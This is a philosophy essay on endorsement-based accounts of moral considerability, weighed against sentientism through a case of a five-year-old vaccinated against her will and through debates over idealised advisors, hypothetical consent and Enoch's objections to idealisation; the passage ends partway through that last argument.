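# Endorsement-based accounts of moral considerability

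## Moral considerability and what might ground it

On an endorsement-based account of moral considerability, a being matters morally because of what it would approve of, or object to, if it understood how others had treated it. The main rival view is that a being matters because it can feel. Almost everyone agrees that adult humans matter morally. According to Spelman's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022), this means roughly that anyone deciding whether to act should take the effects on adult humans into account. People disagree about fetuses, nonhuman animals, plants and ecosystems, and their views on those cases tend to depend on why they think adult humans matter.

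### What it is to count

To be morally considerable, or to have "moral standing" or "moral status", is to count morally for one's own sake. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo 2022) introduces the idea by comparing a person with a painting. Someone might well have a duty not to destroy either, but the two duties have different sources. A vandal who slashes a painting wrongs its owner, or the public who came to see it, but not the painting itself.

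DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, turn this contrast into a definition. X has moral status if and only if

1. moral agents have obligations regarding their treatment of X, and
2. they have those obligations for X's sake.

A car can meet the first condition but fails the second. DeGrazia and Millum then tighten the definition by requiring that X have interests and that the obligations rest on them. They find this plausible partly because it explains why paintings and cars don't count, since these have no interests to promote or set back. The original definition is neutral about what makes a being count, so people who think the answer is sentience, life, or informed endorsement can all accept it. The tighter definition rules out the view that a thing without interests could count. An endorsement theorist who accepts it will have to explain how a being's interests relate to what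 an informed version of that being would approve.

Being morally considerable is also different from being able to recognise that others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* defines a morally considerable being as one whom others can wrong. People can wrong an infant, even though an infant cannot recognise a moral claim or act on one.

Moral theories differ on what it means for a being to count morally. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them a being counts if its welfare is included in the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, non-utilitarians usually hold that there are reasons to act for a being's sake that come before any such total and may conflict with it. On this view, a person who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs the being as well as acting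 wrongly. The idea of endorsement does not obviously commit us to either view.

### Duties to a being and duties about it

We still have duties regarding many things that are not morally considerable in this sense. Smashing a neighbour's car, for example, wrongs the neighbour. A shrine is a harder case, because worshippers may sincerely believe that the shrine itself deserves respect. DeGrazia and Millum are sceptical of this belief because ideas of the sacred vary so much between cultures and religions. They think the shrine has no standing of its own, but that its importance to the worshippers gives them a reason to treat it respectfully. It may also give everyone else a reason to do so, because of the worshippers' interests.

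Immanuel Kant gave a similar account of animals, though a less plausible one. He held that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work violates no duty to the dog. The man damages his own humanity, and cruelty to animals makes people harsher towards one another. DeGrazia and Millum challenge this kind of explanation with a case in which someone repeatedly beats an unowned bird until it dies, and nobody will ever find out. The act damages no property and offends no onlooker, but it still seems wrong. A Kantian could reply that the beating coarsens the attacker. Perhaps it does, but it would be strange if that were all that was wrong with it.

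There can also be good reasons to treat a being *as if* it had a status it lacks. For instance, one might protect all humans under a single simple rule because a subtler rule would invite mistakes and leave vulnerable people exposed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, these reasons are for the sake of the people the simple rule protects from mistakes.

Any endorsement account must therefore appeal to the being's own approval. If a rule protected infants because their parents or some wise observer would object to harming them, it might create strict duties regarding infants, but it would create no duties to them.

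### Whether a being counts, and how much

The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster introduced the term "moral considerability" in a 1978 article, "On Being Morally Considerable". He asked what something must be like to deserve consideration from every rational moral agent. He used "consideration" broadly to include the most basic forms of practical respect, so something could deserve it without having rights.

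Goodpaster distinguished moral considerability from *moral significance*, which concerns "comparative judgments of moral 'weight' in cases of conflict" (quoted in the lecture *Environmental Ethics and the Domain of Morality*). Whether a tree deserves any consideration is a separate question from whether it deserves more or less than a dog, or a dog more or less than a person. He saw no reason to expect the same criterion to answer both.

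The distinction between considerability and significance was especially useful to Goodpaster because he thought that every living thing is considerable, and anyone who thinks so needs a way to explain why a person may cut down a tree to save a life. Fifteen years later, *Moral Consideration and the Environment* (Goodpaster 1993) restated the point that equal considerability is consistent with unequal significance. One could hold that humans are no more considerable than baboons but far more significant, and he thought this might bear on the debate at the time over transplanting baboon livers into human patients. He also warned against sliding from "sakes" to "stakes". A being that has a sake of its own gets a place in moral deliberation, but it does not follow that deliberation must consist in adding up what each party stands to gain or lose.

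Moral weight is how much a morally considerable being's treatment counts against other considerations. It can differ between two beings for reasons unrelated to their status. Suppose, as Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. Then there is a much stronger reason to save a human from death than to save a rabbit, even if the two have the same status. Special relationships can also affect the reasons someone has. A father has a reason not to kill his own child that he does not have with a stranger's child, though the children have the same status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against inferring a being's status simply from the strength of the reasons for treating it well.

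Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Some think it does, and reserve the highest degree, "full moral status", for ordinary adult humans and whoever else qualifies. DeGrazia and Millum start from the principle that comparable interests count equally, whoever has them, so causing moderate pain is as bad in one sentient being as in another. They still give a person's life priority over a simple animal's in most cases, because the person has more to lose, including relationships, projects and values that the animal lacks. They also hold that some beings have rights that block trade-offs against them.

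### Grounds and signs

A *ground* of moral status is whatever it is about a being that makes it count morally. The concept of moral status might seem redundant if we can already talk about interests and obligations. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), one reason to keep it is that it connects our obligations to a being with that being's non-moral properties and capacities. A complete theory has to name the property that grounds moral status and, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* stresses, justify how much of it a being needs.

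A *sign* of moral status is evidence that a being has whatever grounds that status. For example, a fish with a noxious chemical on its lips behaves much as animals in pain do, and does so less after a dose of morphine. Researchers have also found that many other vertebrates share the human brain's receptors for benzodiazepines, compounds that mediate anxiety. DeGrazia and Millum treat facts like these as evidence that the animals have feelings. If feeling grounds moral status, the fish matters because it feels, not because of its behaviour or receptors. A paralysed fish that could not react would matter just as much if it still felt the pain.

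Endorsement could be a sign that a being counts morally or the ground of its counting, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an informed version of a dog would object to the kicks the dog received, simply because they hurt. The objection is then a sign that something bad happened to the dog, and the pain is what made it bad. Anyone who offers endorsement as the *ground* of considerability is making a stronger claim, that the dog counts because of the objection.

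### Sentience as the ground

The standard experience-based account is often called sentientism. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Pain and nausea are examples, as are delight, fear and irritability, and a creature capable of even one such feeling is sentient. Sentientists hold that all and only sentient beings are morally considerable. The view has a long history in utilitarian thought. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the eighteenth century that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Singer is its best-known modern defender. One need not be a utilitarian to hold it, however, and DeGrazia and Millum, who combine it with moral rights, give a clear version of the argument. Its first half runs roughly as follows:

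1. A being has moral status only if it has interests.
2. To have interests, in the relevant sense, is to have a stake in how things go, so that they can go better or worse from one's own point of view.
3. Only a being capable of consciousness has a point of view of this kind.
4. Having a stake also involves caring how things go, and a being that has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences cannot care.
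5. So only sentient beings have moral status.

Every sentient being has at least an interest in avoiding unpleasant experiences. The fact that an act would cause suffering seems to be a reason against doing it. DeGrazia and Millum see no good reason to disregard the interests of any being that has them, so they conclude that all sentient beings have moral status.

The argument depends mostly on the idea of a point of view. Sentientists hold that plants and cars lack one, even though a plant does better with water, a car runs better with oil, and people ordinarily call these things good for the plant and the car. Without a point of view, a plant is not a subject for whom drought could be bad or for whose sake one could water it, and a car is not a subject for whom engine neglect could be bad. The argument also needs its fourth step, because consciousness alone is not enough for sentience.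 DeGrazia and Millum support that step by claiming that to want something is in part to be disposed to feel satisfied on getting it and frustrated on missing it. On this account, a being that registered its surroundings but never felt good or bad about anything would want nothing.

On the sentience account, newborns and birds count morally, even though they are not persons in the sense of having a life story they understand as their own. Corpses do not count, and neither do anencephalic infants, who are born without the higher brain and will never have a conscious experience. Some critics, including Goodpaster, object that the account leaves out living things that cannot feel. Others object that it includes too much, because they think only rational beings count in their own right.

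### Endorsement as the ground

According to endorsement accounts, a being counts morally because a well-informed version of it, looking back, would approve of or object to how others treated it. Sentientists instead ground moral considerability in the capacity to feel. A more modest endorsement account uses this hypothetical approval or objection to determine how much the treatment of a being matters morally, and leaves the question of which beings count to another theory.

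Endorsement-based accounts get their appeal from how people justify their treatment of those who cannot understand the reasons for it. When a nurse vaccinates a screaming two-year-old while the child's father holds her arm still, the adults might naturally say that she would agree if she understood what measles was. A surgeon may ask what an unconscious patient would say if he could wake up and take in the facts. Neither the child nor the patient has consented, and the child is objecting. Full moral status does not normally rule out paternalism (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seven-year-old), and the adults override the child without supposing that she counts for less than they do. They seem to accept that they should be able to justify the treatment *to her*, and imagining that she understands is one way to do so.

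Theories of welfare contain a similar idea. The view that a being's good consists in getting what it prefers has trouble with an addicted smoker who prefers to smoke, or a dog that may want above all to please its abusive owner. One solution, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals, is to count only preferences that the individual forms autonomously and with full information, though several philosophers doubt that animals can form any. Contractualism, which derives moral principles from an agreement that suitably placed parties could reach, is also related. *Towards a Contractualist Account of Moral Considerability* develops T. M. Scanlon's version and concludes that more beings are considerable than the ideal agreement properly represents. If that is right, a being can be considerable without having a say in the agreement, even on a theory built around justification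 to others.

The everyday cases support the endorsement account only up to a point, because in all of them the being already counts. People ask what an informed version of the two-year-old would say about the needle because she matters and they want to treat her properly, not to find out whether she matters. It is a large further step to claim that the verdict of a being's informed version makes that being count, and a smaller but still contestable one to claim that the verdict determines how much the being's treatment counts.

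## The endorsement test, part by part

The endorsement account can take the form of a two-part test. Let S be any being, and let S+ be its informed version, the being S would become with more knowledge, better reasoning or both.

1. *Status.* S is morally considerable if and only if S+ would have a stance on how others treat S.
2. *Treatment.* A treatment T wrongs S to the degree that S+ would object to T.

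A stance can be approval or objection, so a being that everyone treats well still counts. The two parts can be separated, as in the modest account described earlier, which keeps the treatment part and takes its list of morally considerable beings from some other theory.

The schema leaves a good deal open, as an example shows. Ada is five and due a second dose of measles vaccine. Her father has told her there will be no needle today, but there is one. She screams that she doesn't want it and pulls her arm away. He holds her still while the nurse injects her. She cries for a minute, and her arm aches that evening. Have her father and the nurse wronged her, and if so, how badly?

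### What the informed version knows

Suppose Ada+ knows that measles can kill and that the vaccine prevents it, but is otherwise just like Ada. She may still object to the injection. Many adults who know these facts refuse injections out of fear, and a five-year-old tends to care far more about the next few seconds than about the years ahead.

Knowing what an experience is like might do more to change her mind. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends theories on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she were suitably informed. For Sobel, the point of adding information and experience is to give her an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it. On this model, Ada+ would know what a week of measles and the sting of the needle feel like, and she would probably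 choose the sting.

We could also improve her reasoning or remove her fear. Ada+ would then almost certainly approve, but it becomes less clear that the verdict is still Ada's. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the difficulty with two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, one because he is anxious about needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against it. Enoch stipulates that neither the anxiety nor the commitment would survive if the patients were rational, so presumably the rational versions of both would accept. Yet it seems worse to override the Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks this is because she identifies with her commitment, whereas the anxious patient may see his anxiety as foreign to him and want to overcome it. The hypothetical conditions should therefore bring out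 the desires a person identifies with and, to an extent, filter out those she is alienated from.

This filter is hard to apply to a five-year-old. If Ada wishes she were braver, the filter removes her fear. But she may have no view about her fear, and then her present attitudes don't settle whether Ada+ should keep it. We could use the values of the adult she will become. But if that adult is a Christian Scientist who rejects vaccines, Ada+ objects strongly to an injection she would otherwise have welcomed.

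### When she judges

Ada+ could judge the vaccination while she is in the chair and can see the needle, that evening when her arm is sore, or at thirty when she no longer remembers the day. On the endorsement account she judges it afterward, but how long afterward matters. That evening she might accept the vaccine and still resent the hand on her arm. At thirty she would probably find the whole thing trivial.

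The timing also affects what the judge can know. Before the injection, even a very well-informed judge knows only the odds, which favour the vaccine. Afterwards, she could also know the outcome. If Ada has a rare and severe allergic reaction, a judge who knows only the odds still approves, but one who knows the outcome presumably objects.

A less obvious problem arises even when the vaccination goes well. Suppose Ada would never have been exposed to the virus, as is likely where vaccination is nearly universal. In complete hindsight, the injection hurt her briefly and did her no good, so Ada+ might object a little. But it would be odd to conclude that nurses do a slight wrong to most of the children they vaccinate. A retrospective account should either restrict S+ to what people could have known at the time or distinguish treatment that turned out badly for S from treatment that wronged S.

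Enoch doubts that later feelings explain the moral difference between his patients. He imagines an anxious patient who is glad, afterwards, to have had the transfusion against his will, which is close to Ada's case. Overriding him is less bad than overriding the Christian Scientist, and that difference seems to remain even if she also turns out to be perfectly happy with her transfusion. If retrospective endorsement just means being glad afterwards, then the treatment part of the schema has a problem, because two people can be equally glad about treatment that wronged one of them more.

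### What she judges

The endorsement theorist can answer that being glad about a result is different from approving of the act that produced it. Enoch himself notes that a religious rule may forbid receiving a transfusion without implying that it is bad to have received one. The Christian Scientist could then be happy to be alive and still object to what the doctors did.

Ada's case divides in the same way. Ada+ approves if she judges only the result, which is immunity and a sore arm. If she judges the act, she also has to consider that Ada was held down and lied to. She may well forgive the holding but object to the lie, since her father could have had her vaccinated without it. Her verdict could therefore depend on how the adults went about it, even with the same medicine. Enoch thinks that unconsciousness solves the main problem in treating the anxious patient, partly because nobody then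 has to hold him down, but leaves the Christian Scientist's deeper objection in place. If Ada's fear is the only thing against the injection, giving it while she slept would remove most of what Ada+ might object to.

Ada+ could instead judge Ada's life as a whole, but then she will approve of almost anything. A life can be good overall despite a bad minute at the doctor's, or despite far worse things. The test would therefore miss many serious wrongs whenever the victim's life went well overall. This seems a strong reason to have S+ judge the act.

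The wording of the question also matters. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. According to the schema, you wrong him by taking it, because the verdict depends on whether he objects to what you did, not on whether he would have consented if asked.

Enoch mentions that one could handle such cases by asking what an ideal advisor would recommend for the actual, nonideal person. The vaccination case needs something similar. Ada+ has to judge the treatment of a frightened child, and imagining the needle going into her own arm won't help, because she is fearless and wouldn't mind it. She might approve of the vaccine but still object that nobody took five minutes to apply numbing cream.

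### For whose sake she judges

Now suppose Ada is already immune, and the injection is part of a trial that will help other children. Ada+ might approve out of public spirit. If approval for any reason counts, nobody has wronged Ada. But if Ada+ may consider only Ada's own good, she objects, because the injection hurt Ada and did not benefit her.

Theories of well-being face the same choice. Sobel explains that they have traditionally allowed that some of a person's informed desires have no connection with her own good, which helps make room for informed self-sacrifice. John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges includes such a restriction. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if, when fully acquainted with both, she prefers x for itself and apart from moral considerations. Sobel concedes that it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires count.

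Moral considerability means counting for one's own sake, so an account of it needs some such restriction. Otherwise a sufficiently public-spirited S+ could approve almost any sacrifice of S. But "for S's sake" should not mean "for S's welfare". Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not transfuse the Christian Scientist, this is because surviving in that way would be bad for him. Enoch finds this implausible, since the patient might agree that surviving would be good for him and still refuse. If S+ could appeal only to S's welfare, she would have to approve the transfusion and disregard the objection that seemed most clearly the patient's own.

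Perhaps S+ should be able to appeal to S's welfare and to commitments S really has, but not to public spirit that comes only from the idealisation. Ada's own wish to protect her baby brother from measles would then count in favour of the injection, but concern for him that only Ada+ has would not.

### Ground, evidence or limit

Even with all these settings fixed, the schema says only that status and verdict go together. One could use it to make any of three claims:

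- S+'s verdict *grounds* S's status: Ada matters because Ada+ would have a stance on how others treat her.
- The verdict is only *evidence*, or a sign, of S's status: what makes Ada matter is, say, that she can feel.
- The verdict only *limits* what others may do to beings that already count. Ada matters for some other reason, and because she does, others should not treat her in ways to which Ada+ would object.

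The difference between a ground and a sign also matters to theories of well-being. Sobel explains that subjectivists think a person's desires ground what is good for her, rather than merely tracking it.

The obvious worry about grounding is that Ada+ would have reasons for her verdict, and those reasons might do all the work. Enoch sets out a version of this worry about hypothetical consent, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to Ada, it goes like this:

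1. The injection is permissible in virtue of the fact that Ada+ would approve.
2. Ada+ would approve in virtue of certain underlying reasons: measles is dangerous, the vaccine works and the pain is brief.
3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive.
4. So the injection is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So Ada+'s approval does no work in justifying the injection.

Enoch grants the argument up to step 4 and denies that step 5 follows. Biological properties depend on chemical ones, and chemical properties on physical ones, but chemistry still explains things in biology. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If the biological effect would be the same whichever structure it had, solubility is the better explanation. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have accepted a transfusion out of fear of death, out of duty to her family, or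 because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these it is, it seems to be permissible because she would have consented.

Enoch says this shows only that the Transitivity Argument is inconclusive. He also thinks the reply may fail when the hypothetical condition is that the person be *rational*, because asking what she would then accept may already be asking what reasons there are. The more perfectly S+ reasons, the more vulnerable the grounding claim is to this problem.

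The reply is also harder to use for status than for permissibility. Enoch's patients all count already, and they differ in why they would say yes or no. A defender of the grounding claim would need a range of beings whose informed versions object for very different reasons, such as pain, confinement or ruined plans, and those reasons would have to share nothing that explains the beings' status better than the objection does. A sentientist will say that they share being bad from the being's own point of view. Unless the defender can answer this, it is hard to see the objection as more than a sign of status.

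The evidential claim is much safer, though often not very useful. Someone who asks "What would Jesus do?" need not believe that Jesus's doing something makes it right. But Enoch observes that a hypothetical test is helpful as evidence only if its result is easier to know than the underlying reasons. In Ada's case the reasons are easier to know, since we can find out what Ada+ thinks only by thinking about measles and injections ourselves.

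Enoch's examples give the most support to the claim that the verdict is a limit. He considers two unconscious patients for whom survival would be equally good. One would agree to a transfusion if she were awake, and the other, a Christian Scientist, would refuse. Enoch isn't sure that this makes the transfusion permissible in one case and wrong in the other, but he is quite sure that it makes *some* moral difference. He adds that consent can matter by degrees. If boxing is wrong, a punch may be less seriously wrong because the boxer agreed to the fight. This fits the schema, on which S is wronged "to the degree that" S+ would object. A sentientist can accept all of this, however, since both patients can feel.

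### Consent, preference and outside judges

Ada+'s approval is not a kind of consent from Ada, who refused. Consent is a power that has its usual effect only when a person exercises it, and someone who would have exercised it has not done so. Enoch compares using hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent to offering a thirsty person the thought that there might have been water.

Whether this matters depends on why we wanted consent. Enoch distinguishes two concerns that are both called autonomy. *Nonalienation* is living by one's own deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can sometimes serve it. *Sovereignty* is having the last say. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but how much salt he eats is up to him, and what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

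This helps explain why it is so natural to talk about what a child would endorse. Ada does not yet have the final say over her own vaccinations, but her mother does over hers. A nurse who forcibly vaccinates Ada's mother wrongs her, even if an informed version of her would have chosen the vaccine. The schema can accommodate this only if the informed mother judges the nurse's act and objects to the nurse overruling her.

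A simple preference-satisfaction theory implies that it would be better for Ada if the nurse stopped, since that is what she wants. Theories that count only informed preferences may well imply that Ada+ is right about the needle. But both are theories of what is good for someone, and they don't by themselves settle whether Ada's good matters morally or what others owe her.

In ideal-observer theories, the decision belongs to an outsider, usually one who is fully informed and impartial. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places these theories, along with divine command theories, in a broad range that characterise morality by the reactions of certain kinds of individuals. The endorsement account seems to belong there too, with S+ as the relevant individual. An impartial observer would probably approve of Ada's injection partly because it protects other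 children. Ada+ has to be informed without becoming impartial in this way. If the idealisation removes her special concern for Ada, her objections create no more duties *to* Ada than any other wise observer's would.

### Being able to endorse

"Endorsement" also appears in a different family of views, on which a being has a special status because it can endorse or reject its own attitudes. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). As the philosopher McDonald explains, Frankfurt distinguished persons by their ability to form second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An addict has one when he wants a drug but wishes he didn't want it. Frankfurt was writing about persons and free will, but one might think the same ability makes a being matter morally.

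Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, consider a view like this while asking whether some AI systems might soon matter for their own sake. They describe three levels of agency:

- *Intentional agency* is the capacity to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- *Reflective agency* adds the ability to accept or reject those attitudes on reflection.
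- *Rational agency* adds the ability to assess whether they are justified and to adopt principles of conduct.

Long and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that agency of this sort is enough for moral status, even without consciousness. They do not claim it is necessary.

On a reflective-agency view, Ada counts if she can take a stand on her own attitudes, as she perhaps does when she wishes she weren't scared. What she would say about the needle doesn't affect her status. On the endorsement account, her status depends on what verdict Ada+ reaches, and Ada herself need not be able to endorse anything. If reflective agency were necessary for status as well as sufficient, newborns would not count, but an endorsement account could include them, provided they have informed versions at all.

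Reflective endorsement can be central to ethics without being the ground of moral status. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that an impulse gives a person a reason to act only if she can endorse it on reflection. Yet Long and colleagues, citing her 2018 work, list her among the Kantians who now accept sentience as the basis of moral status.

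Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, appeals to attitudes that people actually have, not to those of an informed version of them. Register argues that mental capacities cannot fully explain why persons matter, because a person's brain seems to share them and does not matter in the way that she does. On Register's account, the rest of the explanation is that each person is the object of a pattern of *self-concern*. When someone stubs her toe, for example, the pain, the urge to recoil and her sense of the toe as part of her all belong to the pattern. Register suggests that a similar explanation might extend to sentient animals, since pain and fear are simple analogues of self-concern. On a view like this, Ada's fear and her pulling away from the needle would be part of what makes her matter, while on the endorsement account Ada+ may overrule them.

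## Why an informed version's verdict should count

Ada screams that she doesn't want the needle, and on the endorsement account her screaming matters less than what Ada+ would say. That claim needs a defence, which can come from work on well-being or consent, though the philosophers who did that work were not trying to explain moral status. Theorists of well-being have argued that a person's good is whatever she would want with full information. Theorists of consent have argued that what someone would have agreed to can matter even if nobody asked her.

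### The advisor and the person advised

Richard Brandt developed an influential version of the first idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He tested desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Roughly, her good is what she would want after the therapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that aversion. If it would, Brandt's theory implies that the move is better for him, however he feels about it now.

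Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She finds the idea suggested in the work of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, and names Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, separates two intuitions that make such theories appealing. The first is that a person's good must be linked somehow to what moves her, or could move her. The second is that her informed motivations are better than her uninformed ones. *On the limits of idealized values* illustrates the second with the case of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is in fact a simple, non-conscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way, and it is hard to believe that he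 gains anything from Doggo's "happiness" in the meantime. Full-information theories are meant to respect both intuitions, though Loeb doubts that any single theory can.

It matters whom the informed person is choosing for. Suppose a lost hiker badly wants a map. A fully informed version of him knows every path and has no use for one. If the hiker's good were what his informed version wants for himself, a map would not be good for the real hiker. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. The fallacy is to explain something about a person by what would be true of him under certain conditions, without noticing that those conditions would change the thing being explained.

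According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton designed the version of the theory in "Moral Realism" (1986) to escape this problem. He takes an actual individual, A, gives him "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, and calls the result A+. A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want or seek if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than on what A+ wants for himself. The informed hiker therefore wants the actual hiker to have the map.

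The phrase "want A to want" may create a new difficulty. A+ might want a middling pianist to want a concert career simply because that ambition would make her practise. It wouldn't follow that a concert career is good for her. The endorsement account avoids this difficulty because S+ judges how others treat S and doesn't need to choose S's aims. But the account still needs the rest of Railton's formula. Without it, Ada+, who is fearless, might see no point in the numbing cream.

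### Too many lives for one advisor

To advise the Harvard professor, his informed version needs to know what both moving to Los Angeles and staying would be like for him. Sidgwick wanted the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what he might desire. Sobel recalls that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb all doubted that anyone could have such a forecast of every life open to a person.

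Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a sceptical summary by the essayist Gwern, reconstructs his argument as a series of cases. Either the advisor lives the lives she is comparing or she doesn't. If she doesn't, she may miss whatever only living them could reveal. If she does, there are two ways to arrange it:

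- On the *serial* model, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. But then the later lives are not what they would have been for the actual person. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many cannot experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.
- On the *amnesia* model, she forgets each life before starting the next. Every first kiss can then be a first. But the judgements she forms in the different lives may contradict one another, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, is her verdict.

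Rosati made a similar point about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing between lives with choosing between ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach leaves you with the same tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" involves cultivating certain sensibilities or stifling them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already have a certain character. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

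Loeb also pointed out that learning enough might take many lifetimes, and that the verdict could keep changing as the person learned more. He didn't think it would help to stop at the science of her own day, since her good would then depend implausibly on when she lived. The same facts can also be vivid in different ways, so a film about Los Angeles and a page of statistics could both be accurate but leave the professor with opposite preferences.

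Most of the replies lower the standard that the advisor has to meet. Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an Ideal Advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments target *full* information. If the advisor only had to know everything the actual person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, similarly concedes that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections, though he rejects hypothetical desires altogether. Gwern attacks the premise that the advisor must never err, because any moral system will go wrong in a difficult enough case, and an argument that requires infallibility would therefore refute them all.

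A commenter on Gwern's summary makes what seems to me a better suggestion, that a good theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of "baldness" shouldn't sort every head into bald and not bald. If some equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, perhaps neither life is better for her.

Two replies are bolder. Gerald Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) defends the full-information theory against Rosati. In Gwern's summary, Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 dissertation Gwern also summarises, doubts that the advisor has to live the lives at all. He has trouble seeing how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, and thinks that knowing the facts about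 a life could be enough to assess it. That would make both the serial and amnesia models unnecessary. The pineapple case from the previous section counts against this view, though, because someone who knows every fact about the fruit except how it tastes seems to lack the knowledge that would make her want it.

The endorsement account requires less of S+. Ada+ has to know what a week of measles and an injection are like, as many ordinary people do, but she doesn't have to rank all the lives Ada might lead. The problem returns when the treatment determines what sort of person someone will become. Parents who raise a daughter in a strict religious order, with little contact outside it, are choosing her sensibilities for her. An S+ who could judge that upbringing from no particular standpoint would closely resemble Rosati's chameleon.

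### An advisor one wouldn't recognise

Rosati's other objection is that even if the advisor is possible, the actual person doesn't have to care what the advisor thinks. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

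The first of Loeb's intuitions makes this objection persuasive. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), Noggle likewise holds that desire-based theories start from the thought that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. The more S+ differs from S, the harder it is to claim that the verdict belongs to S.

Sobel thinks the worry about alienation is easy to exaggerate. If he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits him even though he doesn't want it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to something about the child. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires one would form on hearing the answer seemed threateningly alien.

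I find this convincing for ice cream and less so for the tactless friend. Learning about butter pecan shows Sobel what he would enjoy without changing his tastes, but empathy gives the woman a new concern. Brandt's professor could fit either case. The therapy may show him that his fear of leaving Harvard rests on a mistake about Los Angeles, or it may wear away a loyalty he would have been sorry to lose. Rosati objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, which leaves no proper room for questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals belong among her motivations too. On that view, the professor's advisor would have to give weight to any ideal of loyalty the professor has.

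Sobel suggested in 1994 that an advisor with boundless knowledge might find the actual person's life so limited that she wished him dead, much as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Gwern dismisses this as obvious anthropomorphism, the projection of human reactions onto an ideal judge. But A+ is supposed to be A with more knowledge, so we should expect him to react as a human would. A better reply draws on Railton's wording, which has A+ say what he would want if he were in A's condition. A man in that condition does not miss powers he never had. This may not be enough, because A+ is still the one doing the wanting, and he knows what A is missing.

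On the two-part schema, if S+ wishes S dead out of this sort of pity, S is still morally considerable, because S+ has a stance on how others treat S. Yet killing S painlessly would not wrong S, because S+ would not object. The defender could avoid this result by requiring S+ to respect S's own wish to go on living, or by giving S+ only the information that bears on the treatment in question. Both repairs limit the idealisation, so the defender needs a principle for deciding how much of it to keep.

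### Why idealise at all?

Enoch's article *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenged the right of these theorists to any idealisation whatever. His target includes every view on which an idealised response *makes* something valuable, whether the subject is well-being, reasons or morality, so it includes the endorsement account. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. We normally idealise a procedure so that it will track a fact that does not depend on it. People charge the battery in a watch because they want it to show the right time.
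2. If the watch's reading made it the time it is, this reason for charging the battery would disappear. Whatever the watch showed would be right.
3. On an idealised-response theory, the informed response creates the value. It does not track a value that was already there.
4. So the theorist cannot justify idealising in the normal way.
5. Nothing else justifies it either, unless the theorist is openly revising our ordinary idea of value.
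6. So, apart from revisionary versions, these theories idealise ad hoc.

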